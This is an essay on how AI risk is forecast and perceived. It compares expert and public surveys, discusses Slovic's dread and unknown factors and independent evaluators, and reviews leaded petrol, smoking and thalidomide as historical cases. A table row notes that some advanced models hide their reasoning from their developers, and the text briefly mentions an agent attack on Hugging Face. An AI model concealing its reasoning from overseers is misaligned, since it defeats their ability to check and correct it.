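In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise Grace and colleagues for asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction, arguing that this hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. In summer 2024, O'Donovan's team asked 4,260 AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

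This result is consistent with the earlier survey, since a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The 3% also excludes closely related answers. Another 4% named alignment and control, 2% named advanced AI and 1% named human disempowerment, so up to about a tenth of the answers concerned the dangers of very powerful AI, which is still a small minority. Quoting only the probability survey would suggest that extinction dominates researchers' thinking.

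Estimates given as percentages can be unreliable when a risk is very small. In one experiment connected with the tournament, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers changed the phrasing. Experts may be less affected by phrasing, but they too have no experience of how a 0.1% chance of extinction differs from a 1% chance.

Researchers can also misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented panellists' answers to one question as the probability of each pace of AI progress. Readers noticed that the question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later describe that pace, and the institute corrected both the post and the report.

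### Forecasts that were too slow

The tournament's short-term questions are the best test of how well these forecasters predict AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

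The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that the institute could score. Both groups were more accurate than educated members of the public, but neither beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so a panel's median is a safer guide than the forecast of its most famous member.

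Later forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 2025, the panel's experts had given a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. In November, mathematicians had a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI.

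Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. Measures of real work inside companies, such as those Naam used, make the scenario look further off.

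The project nevertheless shortened its forecasts sharply on 10 November 2026. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

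Changing a forecast in response to evidence is good practice. But a regulator who had planned in October to have safety tests ready by 2029 would have learned in November that the tests might come two years too late. When forecast dates move this far, preparing tests and legal powers early is better than relying on a fixed schedule, since having them too soon does much less harm than not having them in time.

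### Why good capability forecasts are not enough

In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters included both worried and unworried people, so accuracy in predicting AI's progress gives little basis for deciding whose risk estimates to trust.

One reason is that a catastrophe depends on much more than a model's abilities. Someone has to misuse the model or lose control of it, safeguards have to fail, and governments, hospitals or armies have to respond too late or in the wrong way. Nardo notes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that forecasters with good records on AI earned them mainly on technical questions. *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, correctly described chatbots developing into agents, but its political and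 cultural predictions mostly failed.

Another reason is that when a disaster is rare, there is almost no opportunity to find out whose forecast was right. Suppose no existential catastrophe has happened by 2100. The sceptical group in the adversarial collaboration gave that outcome a probability of 99.88%, and the concerned group gave it 80%. The outcome would therefore favour the sceptics by a ratio of only about 1.25 to 1 (99.88/80), which is weaker evidence than correctly calling a single coin toss.

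Decisions about pacing also require a forecast of how much a delay would reduce the danger, which is different from the kind of forecast that usually earns people a good record. The institute's experts gave a catastrophe by 2050 a 5% chance if AI progress is rapid and a 1% chance if it is slow, but that does not prove that slowing AI would remove four percentage points of risk. A world with slow progress might differ in other ways, such as having had an early accident that made governments more careful.

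According to Alexander, AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. He says they did noticeably worse on conditional questions, about what will happen if something else happens first, when the institute tested them about a year ago. The institute is now studying cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can replay the game from a saved position after changing a single thing, but nobody can do that with the release of a frontier model.

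### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but AI has never caused human extinction, and no other event is similar enough to use instead. The second is to rely on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to predict an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The third is personal judgement, which is all that remains for AI. They argue that a government needs a better justification than this before it restricts what people may do, especially when nobody can show that the forecasters are good at estimating such rare events.

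Defenders of expert estimates often reply that decision-makers have to judge the risk anyway. A government that lets companies continue is acting as though the danger is small enough to accept, even if it never states a number. Stating one at least lets other people question it. This is a good reason to ask experts for estimates, but it does not make the estimates accurate, and a figure with a decimal point may lead officials to believe that someone has measured the risk.

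Defenders can also point out that even the low estimates are high by the standards of ordinary safety decisions. A 0.3% chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2030 means about 2.5 million deaths on average. The danger could be many times smaller and still deserve serious attention. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that multiplying an unfounded probability by an enormous harm will justify almost any policy, including ones that make things worse.

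The most persuasive reply relies on comparisons instead of exact numbers. In the institute's 2026 survey, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about the size of the danger from AI, but both thought it deserved more resources. Agreement among people who otherwise disagree is useful evidence of where to direct effort, even if nobody knows whether the true probability is 0.1% or 10%.

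Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest against any rule that would block a release once a forecast of catastrophe passed a certain number, because a change in wording could reverse the decision. It is weaker against using forecasts to decide what to prepare for. They favour policies that would help across a wide range of estimates. Better protection against cyberattacks, for example, is worth having even if AI never threatens anyone's survival. Their argument also mostly doesn't apply to tests of a single model, since evaluators can repeat a test and see whether they get the same result.

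### Who counts as an expert

Expert estimates of AI risk depend partly on which experts researchers ask. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of the movement consider AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. Some of the specialists may have joined because they had studied the risk and found it large, so their membership does not discredit them. But a panel drawn heavily from this movement will probably report more concern than specialists as a whole would.

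Volunteering has a similar effect. Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves and rate the risks they knew best, and acknowledge that both choices may have favoured especially worried people. Of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues invited, only 7.6% started the survey and about 5% completed it. The direction of the bias there is hard to guess, because researchers annoyed by warnings they consider exaggerated also have a reason to answer.

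Knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing how it could cause harm. A machine-learning researcher may understand why a model gives a certain answer about a virus without knowing whether the answer would help anyone grow one. A virologist could judge that, and a power grid operator would be a better judge of an attack on electricity supplies. A decision about one release should therefore rely on experts in the specific danger being tested. A general panel of AI researchers is more useful for estimating how quickly capabilities will improve.

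### Financial interest

People who work for AI companies have reasons to err in both directions. Understating a danger can get a product to market sooner, while exaggerating a model's power can impress investors or help justify rules that burden smaller rivals. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. The two groups hardly differed on many other questions. For example, 43% of industry researchers and 47% of university researchers thought companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their work.

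Company leaders made good predictions about AI capabilities despite their financial interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Company leaders expected slightly too much progress, AI experts expected too little, and superforecasters and the public expected even less. Assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts. Leaders could see their own unreleased models, which probably helped. Their record gives much less reason to trust them when they call a model safe, because safety claims are harder to check and leaders profit if people believe them.

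Critics of the industry can have interests too. A charity that raises money to prevent an AI catastrophe has a financial reason not to conclude that the danger is negligible, and a researcher who has warned of one for years has a reputation to defend. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the organisation behind the survey of 2,778 researchers focuses on existential risk. Saeri and colleagues received funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed their design but did not influence the analysis. They published their questions, data and funding source, so readers can judge such influences.

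### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside panels are more independent than employees but have less information. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators to combine independence with access to information, and Anthropic has promised to admit them. They could examine models before release and see test results that the company would prefer not to publish.

Evaluators' independence depends on the terms of their work. If the company chooses its evaluators, pays them and can dismiss them, they have a reason to soften bad news. Financial auditors face the same pressure, because the firms they inspect are also their clients. Evaluators who hope for a job at the company may hesitate to annoy it. Those who work with its staff every day may come to share the staff's assumptions without noticing.

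To reduce these pressures, a public body could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. Evaluators could also move between companies every year or two and wait a set period before taking a job at one. Most importantly, they would need the right to report a danger to a regulator, and to publish their disagreement with a company's risk report, without asking the company first. Some details would have to stay secret, since a full account of how a model helped to design a weapon could be dangerous. An evaluator could still publish the conclusion and give the evidence to officials with security clearance.

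## Why do the public and experts disagree about risk?

An independent evaluator who finds a model safe may still fail to persuade the public, because the two can disagree about more than the test results. In the summer and autumn of 2024, Pew put the same questions to more than 5,000 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 11% were more excited than concerned. Among the experts, 15% were more concerned and 47% more excited.

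The gap depended heavily on the topic. The election and news figures come from Pew Research Center's questions about the next 20 years.

| View | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
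| Expect AI to harm the news people get | 51% | 56% |
| Expect AI to harm elections | 50% | 61% |

The experts look more worried about elections partly because 23% of the public were not sure what to expect. The two groups largely agreed on regulation. Both were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and most people in both groups doubted that it could regulate AI effectively or that companies would develop AI responsibly.

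The experts Pew Research Center surveyed were AI specialists in general, not specialists in risk, and Pew cautions that the results represent only the experts who responded. People who study AI's dangers have different priorities. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to pick the three risks that worried them most, the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%) and concentration of power (24%). Pew's results show that people who work on AI are less worried than the public, but they don't show whether the same is true of people who study its risks.

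The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University also asked the public and experts about AI's effects by 2040. The public was more likely than the experts to expect harm to employment (55% against 43%), but less likely to expect harm to privacy (66% against 79%), politics and elections (51% against 67%) and equality of wealth (37% against 70%). The experts came from a non-scientific canvass, so their exact percentages mean little, but they differed from the public in the same direction as Pew's experts on jobs and elections.

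### More hope, and more expectation of disaster

Much of the disagreement is about AI's benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their worldwide survey of AI researchers with a British government survey from 2023. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the British public thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

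Newer surveys show the same gap in optimism. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 57.5% of the experts it surveyed and 42% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. But about two-thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, by 2050, an AI disaster would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, the experts' median estimate was 62% and the public's was 35%, even though the experts were the more optimistic group.

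One explanation is that the experts expect more powerful AI. They thought it would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030, seven years earlier than the public expected, and more capable AI could bring both larger benefits and larger accidents. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey in which 41% of AI scientists, but only 21% of the public, saw both high risks and high benefits. A decision-maker therefore can't assume that an uneasy public thinks the risk is higher than experts do, or that an enthusiastic expert thinks it is low.

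The public seems to take the most extreme outcomes more seriously than experts do. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios about the next ten years, drawn from a list of 71. Compared with the experts, the public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control. Experts may expect serious accidents by 2050 but doubt that anything so drastic will happen within a decade.

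### Chosen and imposed risks

Psychologists and engineers studied disagreements about risk long before AI became a public concern. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from behaviour how much risk people accept. He compared each activity's deaths per hour of exposure with its benefits. People seemed to tolerate about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them, such as electricity generation. The risk they tolerated also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they accepted about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

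Starr's method assumes that people approve of the risks they live with, but they may not know about a danger or may be unable to stop it. Treating chatbot use as approval of AI has the same problem.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). As *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* explains, participants rated 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including whether people took the risk voluntarily, whether they could control it and how new it was. Participants considered many existing risks too high, which contradicted Starr's assumption. As Starr had thought, they would accept more danger from a more beneficial activity. They set stricter standards for risks that were unfamiliar or hard to control, as well as for involuntary ones.

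The same AI model can pose both chosen and imposed risks. A programmer who lets an AI agent edit files has chosen the risk and can switch the agent off, but a hospital whose computers are targeted by someone else's agent has no such choice. An estimate of total expected damage would add these harms together, while most people would judge them differently.

### Dread and the unknown

Slovic and colleagues found that many of these characteristics were correlated, and grouped them into two main factors, dread and the unknown. According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a risk scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, involuntary, unfair, fatal or potentially catastrophic, and high on the unknown factor if it is unfamiliar, hard to observe or slow to show its effects.

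In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported how different groups had ranked 30 hazards by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while experts in risk assessment put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed each hazard's annual deaths. Ordinary people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but they also considered other things when judging risk. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more they wanted the government to regulate it.

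AI can be placed on the two factors using the survey evidence, although this gives a rough judgement and not a measured score:

| Characteristic | Factor | How AI compares |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially catastrophic | Dread | High: 73% of Americans are at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival |
| Uncontrollable | Dread | Fairly high: Brauner's German public took loss of control more seriously than experts did |
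| Involuntary | Dread | Mixed: people can avoid a chatbot more easily than an employer's hiring software |
| Unfamiliar | Unknown | Mixed: half of US adults use chatbots, but very few think of agents when they hear "AI" |
| Hard to observe | Unknown | High: a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision |
| Poorly understood by scientists | Unknown | High: some advanced models hide their reasoning from their developers |

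On this evidence, AI belongs near nuclear power on Slovic's map, high on dread and fairly high on the unknown. But "AI" covers technologies as different as a chatbot that suggests recipes, which would score low on both factors, and an autonomous weapon, which would score high on both.

Ratings also suggest that a two-factor account is too simple. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including AI. The nine characteristics together explained about 82% of the differences in how risky people thought these sources were. But newness and being unknown were linked at least as strongly to the dread factor as to the second factor, so the two factors may not be separate.

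Slovic's theory also predicts that a small accident can cause great alarm if people read it as a sign of worse to come. Amodei treated the agent attack on Hugging Face as such a sign. But opinion in Quinnipiac's polls barely moved, perhaps because few people had heard of the attack or because most had already made up their minds.

### Beliefs that fit the group

Dread and unfamiliarity help explain why one hazard frightens people more than another, but not why two people disagree about the same hazard. *Evaluating Determinants of Environmental Risk Perception for Risk Management in Contaminated Sites* describes one explanation, cultural theory, which holds that people's beliefs about risk reflect the values and interests of their social group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed this into a theory of cultural cognition, arguing that people tend to accept evidence that fits their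 group's values and doubt evidence that threatens those values. Someone who values free enterprise, for example, has a reason to doubt warnings that would justify restricting industry.

In 2012 Kahan and colleagues tested whether ignorance caused the disagreement about climate change, using a sample of about 1,500 US adults. The people who knew most about science and were best with numbers were the most divided, when they should have agreed most if ignorance were the cause. An earlier experiment on nanotechnology, which few people then knew much about, had a similar result. People who read balanced information about it split along cultural lines, while people who read nothing did not.

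AI doesn't yet fit this pattern well. In a survey of US adults, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue, though the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. The parties have since moved apart on whether AI is developing too quickly, but majorities of both still say it is. Cultural cognition therefore explains little of the present gap between experts and the public. It could matter more if one party adopts AI safety as its cause, because the other party's supporters might then discount experts' warnings.

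### A regulator that followed public concern

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked whether its priorities matched its experts' view of the risks. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 EPA managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems separately by cancer risk, other health risks, damage to nature, and effects on welfare such as property damage.

The agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched these rankings. Its staff considered indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses) and other indoor air pollution serious dangers, but the agency did little about them. It spent heavily on hazardous waste sites, which worried the public much more than they worried the staff. Congress was partly responsible because it had written the laws that set the agency's tasks.

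An AI regulator could face the same choice. It would devote much of its effort to jobs and the misuse of personal data if it followed the public in Pew's survey, but would start with weapons and cyberattacks if it followed Saeri's panel.

The experts' rankings were an incomplete guide to what the EPA should have done. The experts often had little data and relied on judgement. They also ranked the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already spending money on it. Similarly, an AI danger may look small because a company's safeguards are working, which is a poor reason to remove them. The experts also deliberately left out whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fairly shared. The psychologists had found that people care about these qualities, and a project that left them out could not show that the public was wrong to care.

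### Facts, values, harm and trust

The public and experts may disagree about the facts, about how to weigh good and bad outcomes, about who should bear the harm, or about whether to trust those in charge. A decision-maker needs to know which kind of disagreement is involved because the remedies differ.

Disagreement about facts is easiest to see in predictions of what AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, which published the research. By 2030, 91% of staff but only 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally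 strong. The two groups seem to agree about what powerful AI would do to jobs but disagree about how soon it will arrive, a factual question that events will settle.

Values are harder to measure. Brauner and colleagues estimated how much perceived risks and benefits each contributed to people's overall opinion of AI. Risk counted about half as much as benefit for the public, and about a third as much for the experts. This suggests that the public would want more safety for the same benefit. But disliking AI may itself lead people to rate its risks high and its benefits low, so the figures don't prove that the two groups have different values. The two groups also agreed more about which outcomes would be good or bad than about which were likely.

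Experts and the public can also want different policies when their forecasts are similar. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that the median economist and the median member of the public both expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of about 2.5%. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers, 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% supported a job guarantee, while the public supported all three. Some of this difference may reflect different beliefs about how well each policy would work, but people can also agree on a forecast and disagree about what society owes those who lose their jobs. Opinions about AI's economic effects also differed more within each group than between groups, so "the experts" and "the public" are rough labels.

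Experts also stand to gain more from AI and lose less. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts but only 24% of the public thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be able to train models on copyrighted work without consent. Of 76 academics and industry professionals, 31% said yes, compared with 4% of 212 members of the public. Loakman and Lin point out that many AI jobs are highly paid and that looser rules could help practitioners' careers. Their sample was small and partly recruited through social media, but O'Donovan and colleagues also found that about a quarter of AI researchers would allow companies to train on anything publicly available.

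Many people evidently worry about how AI will affect others, not just themselves. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 64% of UK adults expected automation and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, while only 14% were worried about their own current job.

People with the same technical knowledge can disagree about how much to trust AI companies. In Pew's survey, 60% of AI experts at universities lacked confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The company experts may know more about their employers' safeguards, or they may be less willing to think badly of their employers.

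Suppose a company wants to release a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Engineers could use it to repair the flaws, and criminals could use it to break in. Each kind of disagreement about the release would need a different response:

| Source of disagreement | The question | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Will the model help attackers more than defenders? | Test it on realistic computer networks and publish the results |
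| Values | How much faster repair would justify a small chance of a major attack? | Let elected representatives decide, perhaps after a deliberative poll |
| Who bears the harm | Why should a hospital with old computers suffer so that software companies can save money? | Give hospitals early access and help with repairs, and make the company liable for damage |
| Trust | Will the company notice misuse and admit it? | Let an independent auditor inspect its records and report problems |

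Choosing the wrong response wastes time and can make people angrier. A hospital manager who accepts every test result but can't afford to replace the computers doesn't need another briefing on the model's safety. An auditor would not satisfy someone who trusts the company but thinks no saving justifies the risk. Most real disputes will involve several of these disagreements. Facts and values are also hard to separate in practice, because deciding which harms to measure is a value judgment.

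### Is public worry just ignorance?

Scientists and officials have often assumed that people fear a technology because they don't understand it, and that better information would reassure them. Social scientists call this the deficit model.

The explanation that the public knows less about AI than experts do has some support. Half of Americans have heard only "a little" about AI, and experts have forecast its progress more accurately than the public has. Nick Allum, Patrick Sturgis and colleagues (2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more about science were slightly more favourable towards it. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more.

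But the effect Allum and colleagues found was small, and Brauner and colleagues also cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI. In Loakman and Lin's survey, members of the public who worked in technology outside AI did not differ significantly from those in other fields. Even experts differ among themselves. Among Pew's AI experts, 24% of women and 11% of men were more concerned than excited, a difference that ignorance is unlikely to explain. In deliberative polls and at the Harvard debate, learning about AI made some people more positive and others more worried.

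O'Donovan and colleagues call the ignorance explanation flawed. One of the best-known reasons comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Rain had left radioactive caesium on their hills. The government banned the sale of affected sheep and, on scientific advice, said the ban would last about three weeks, but some restrictions lasted until 2012. The scientists had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as clay does, but in the acid, peaty soil of the hills it stayed available to plants, and the sheep kept eating it. The farmers lacked the scientists' knowledge of radiation but knew things about the land and how their sheep grazed that the scientists did not. They found that the experts ignored what they said, and they became less willing to believe official reassurances.

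AI developers can have the same kind of blind spot. A developer may know how often a model makes mistakes in tests, while a nurse knows that nobody on a busy night shift will have time to check its answers. The nurse's worry is evidence about the risk, even if the nurse can't explain how the model works.

Correcting the public's mistakes might not make people more comfortable. Compared with experts, the public expects slower AI progress and considers a major AI disaster about half as likely. If people adopted the experts' forecasts, many would have more reason to want slower deployment.

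## When has public comfort run ahead of the evidence?

The public can also be too relaxed about a danger that specialists have already noticed. Millions of people willingly used leaded petrol, cigarettes and thalidomide while evidence against them was growing, or before anyone had properly looked for it. Chatbots that people become emotionally attached to may be a newer case, though much of the evidence about them is still disputed.

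We can compare these products by asking what the public accepted and how we know, what experts knew and when, how fast the product spread, what harm it did, and what corrected the mistake. The older cases are useful for seeing how public comfort becomes misplaced and how long a correction can take. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because they are famous for ending badly.

### Leaded petrol

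In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, the badly timed burning of fuel that wastes power and can damage the engine. Leaded petrol went on sale in a few American markets on 1 February 1923. Drivers noticed the smoother engine at once but could not detect the lead in the exhaust.

Scientists objected to leaded gasoline before it first went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, an expert on industrial poisons, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson insisted that spreading lead so widely would be a catastrophic mistake, as Kovarik recounts in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*.

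In October 1924, men handling the concentrated lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey became violently insane, and five of them died. A company spokesman told reporters, "Nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest." New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and newspapers began to ask whether it would poison everyone else.

Nobody measured how comfortable the public was with leaded petrol in the 1920s, because modern opinion polling did not begin until the 1930s. Press coverage suggests that many people were alarmed at first. Officials then reassured them, and later sales figures show that drivers bought the fuel in enormous quantities. Henderson (1925) complained in a letter that New York's Public Health Council had virtually authorised sales to the public that February. Henderson wanted a commission to investigate first.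 The US Bureau of Mines had already tested the fuel, but the New York newspaper The World reported critics' suspicions that the industry could have influenced those tests.

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, the head of the Public Health Service, called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales. Industry executives defended the additive and said there was no alternative, a claim that Kovarik's *Ethyl lead gas history* describes as false and meant to protect profits. Henderson had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public or the government noticed.

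The conference lasted one day and handed the question to a committee of specialists. They examined about 250 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that they saw no good grounds for a ban. They also warned that longer use might reveal harm that their short study had missed, and they asked the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed, but the government left most of the later research to industry-paid scientists. By the late 1930s most American petrol contained lead.

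Lead damages children's developing brains at levels too low to make them visibly ill. In 2022 the sociologist Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that lead exposure in early childhood, much of it from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, a loss too small for any parent to detect in one child.

Independent research ended the industry's control over the science about fifty years after the first warnings. New cars also needed unleaded petrol because lead ruined their catalytic converters, the devices that clean exhaust gases. The US began limiting lead in petrol in the 1970s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

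A government that ignored public opinion in 1926 and followed its official experts would still have allowed leaded petrol. Hamilton and Henderson turned out to be right, but the committee's members were experts too, and they had new data. However, they examined adult men for only a few months, which could reveal little about a poison that builds up over years and does most of its damage to children. The committee recognised part of this problem and asked for continued study, which was probably the best advice the government didn't follow.

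### Cigarettes

There is much better evidence of what people thought about smoking. In 1954, 45% of American adults told Gallup that they had smoked a cigarette in the past week. Gallup also asked that year whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and 41% said yes, 31% said no and 26% didn't know.

The scientific case had become much stronger four years earlier. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 similar men in hospital for other reasons. Almost all the men smoked; the exceptions were two of the lung cancer patients and 27 of the others. The cancer patients were also more likely to be heavy smokers. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a similar comparison of American patients the same year.

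Studies of this kind can't rule out that smokers differ from non-smokers in some other way that causes cancer. Doll and Hill therefore began following tens of thousands of British doctors, recording how much they smoked and what they later died of. By the mid-1950s, the doctors' deaths also suggested a link between smoking and cancer, as the hospital comparisons had.

When Gallup asked two questions in 1954 about reports linking smoking to lung cancer, 82% and 90% of Americans were aware of them, about twice the proportion who believed that the link was real. Gallup found that belief then grew slowly, to about half the public in the 1960s, seven in ten in the 1970s and eight in ten in the 1980s.

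Vague questions would have hidden this disbelief. In 1949, 60% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was harmful, but the follow-up questions suggested they had something much milder than cancer in mind. A poll that finds people "concerned" about AI could mislead in the same way.

Cigarette companies worked to prolong doubt about the evidence that smoking was harmful. In 1954 the six main American manufacturers created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which offered lucrative work to scientists willing to question the evidence, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. The committee operated under various names until state attorneys general forced it to close in the late 1990s. Smokers who thought that scientists were still arguing had a reason to wait before giving up something they enjoyed, so the companies did not need to persuade anyone that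 cigarettes were safe.

Some scientists did disagree for reasons of their own. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, pointed out that a shared genetic cause might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Fisher also advised the tobacco industry, but his objection was reasonable in 1950. It became much less plausible as researchers found that heavier smokers had a higher risk and that the risk fell among people who quit.

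Specialists were also slow to recognise that smoking is addictive. *Popular Science* was still repeating the idea that smoking was a habit and not an addiction for most people, a view the magazine now says was common in 1964. The Surgeon General's own advisers took a similar position that year. The mistake matters because, if smokers struggle to stop, continued cigarette sales don't show that they have weighed the danger and accepted it.

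For a long time governments did little to slow cigarette sales. *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* describes few controls and heavy advertising on radio and television in the 1950s, despite the well-publicised studies. The politics changed quickly after the Surgeon General's report of 1964 concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Marist Poll cites a survey from January 1965 in which 62% of Americans supported warning labels on cigarette packets and 29% opposed them. Behaviour took much longer to change. The share of adults who smoked was 42% in 1957 and 43% in 1972, then fell to 26% by 1997.

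Nobody can point to one event that corrected public opinion about smoking. As the evidence accumulated over several decades, governments added warnings, advertising restrictions, higher taxes and smoke-free workplaces. The delay did great harm. An older National Cancer Institute estimate, which the trade publication ISHN cites, put US deaths from smoking at 443,000 a year.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and began selling it in West Germany as a sedative in 1957. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) describes how people could buy it without a prescription, believed it had no side effects and came to value it as a treatment for morning sickness. Companies eventually sold it in 46 countries. Sales are again the main evidence of public comfort, but here patients mostly shared their doctors' confidence.

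There was very little evidence behind that confidence. Rats survived even huge doses, according to the American Council on Science and Health, but their survival did not show that the drug was safe during pregnancy. In December 1960 a British doctor, Leslie Florence, published a letter reporting painful tingling in the hands and feet of patients who had taken the drug for a long time. This was a warning about nerve damage in adults, and doctors had not yet connected the drug with birth defects.

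The American licensee had applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had worked there for one month. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that Kelsey later recalled thinking that "this couldn't be the perfect drug with no risk". US law required the company to show that the drug was safe before selling it, but John Swann, an FDA historian, told the radio programme The World (2013) that the company's evidence "looked more like testimonials".

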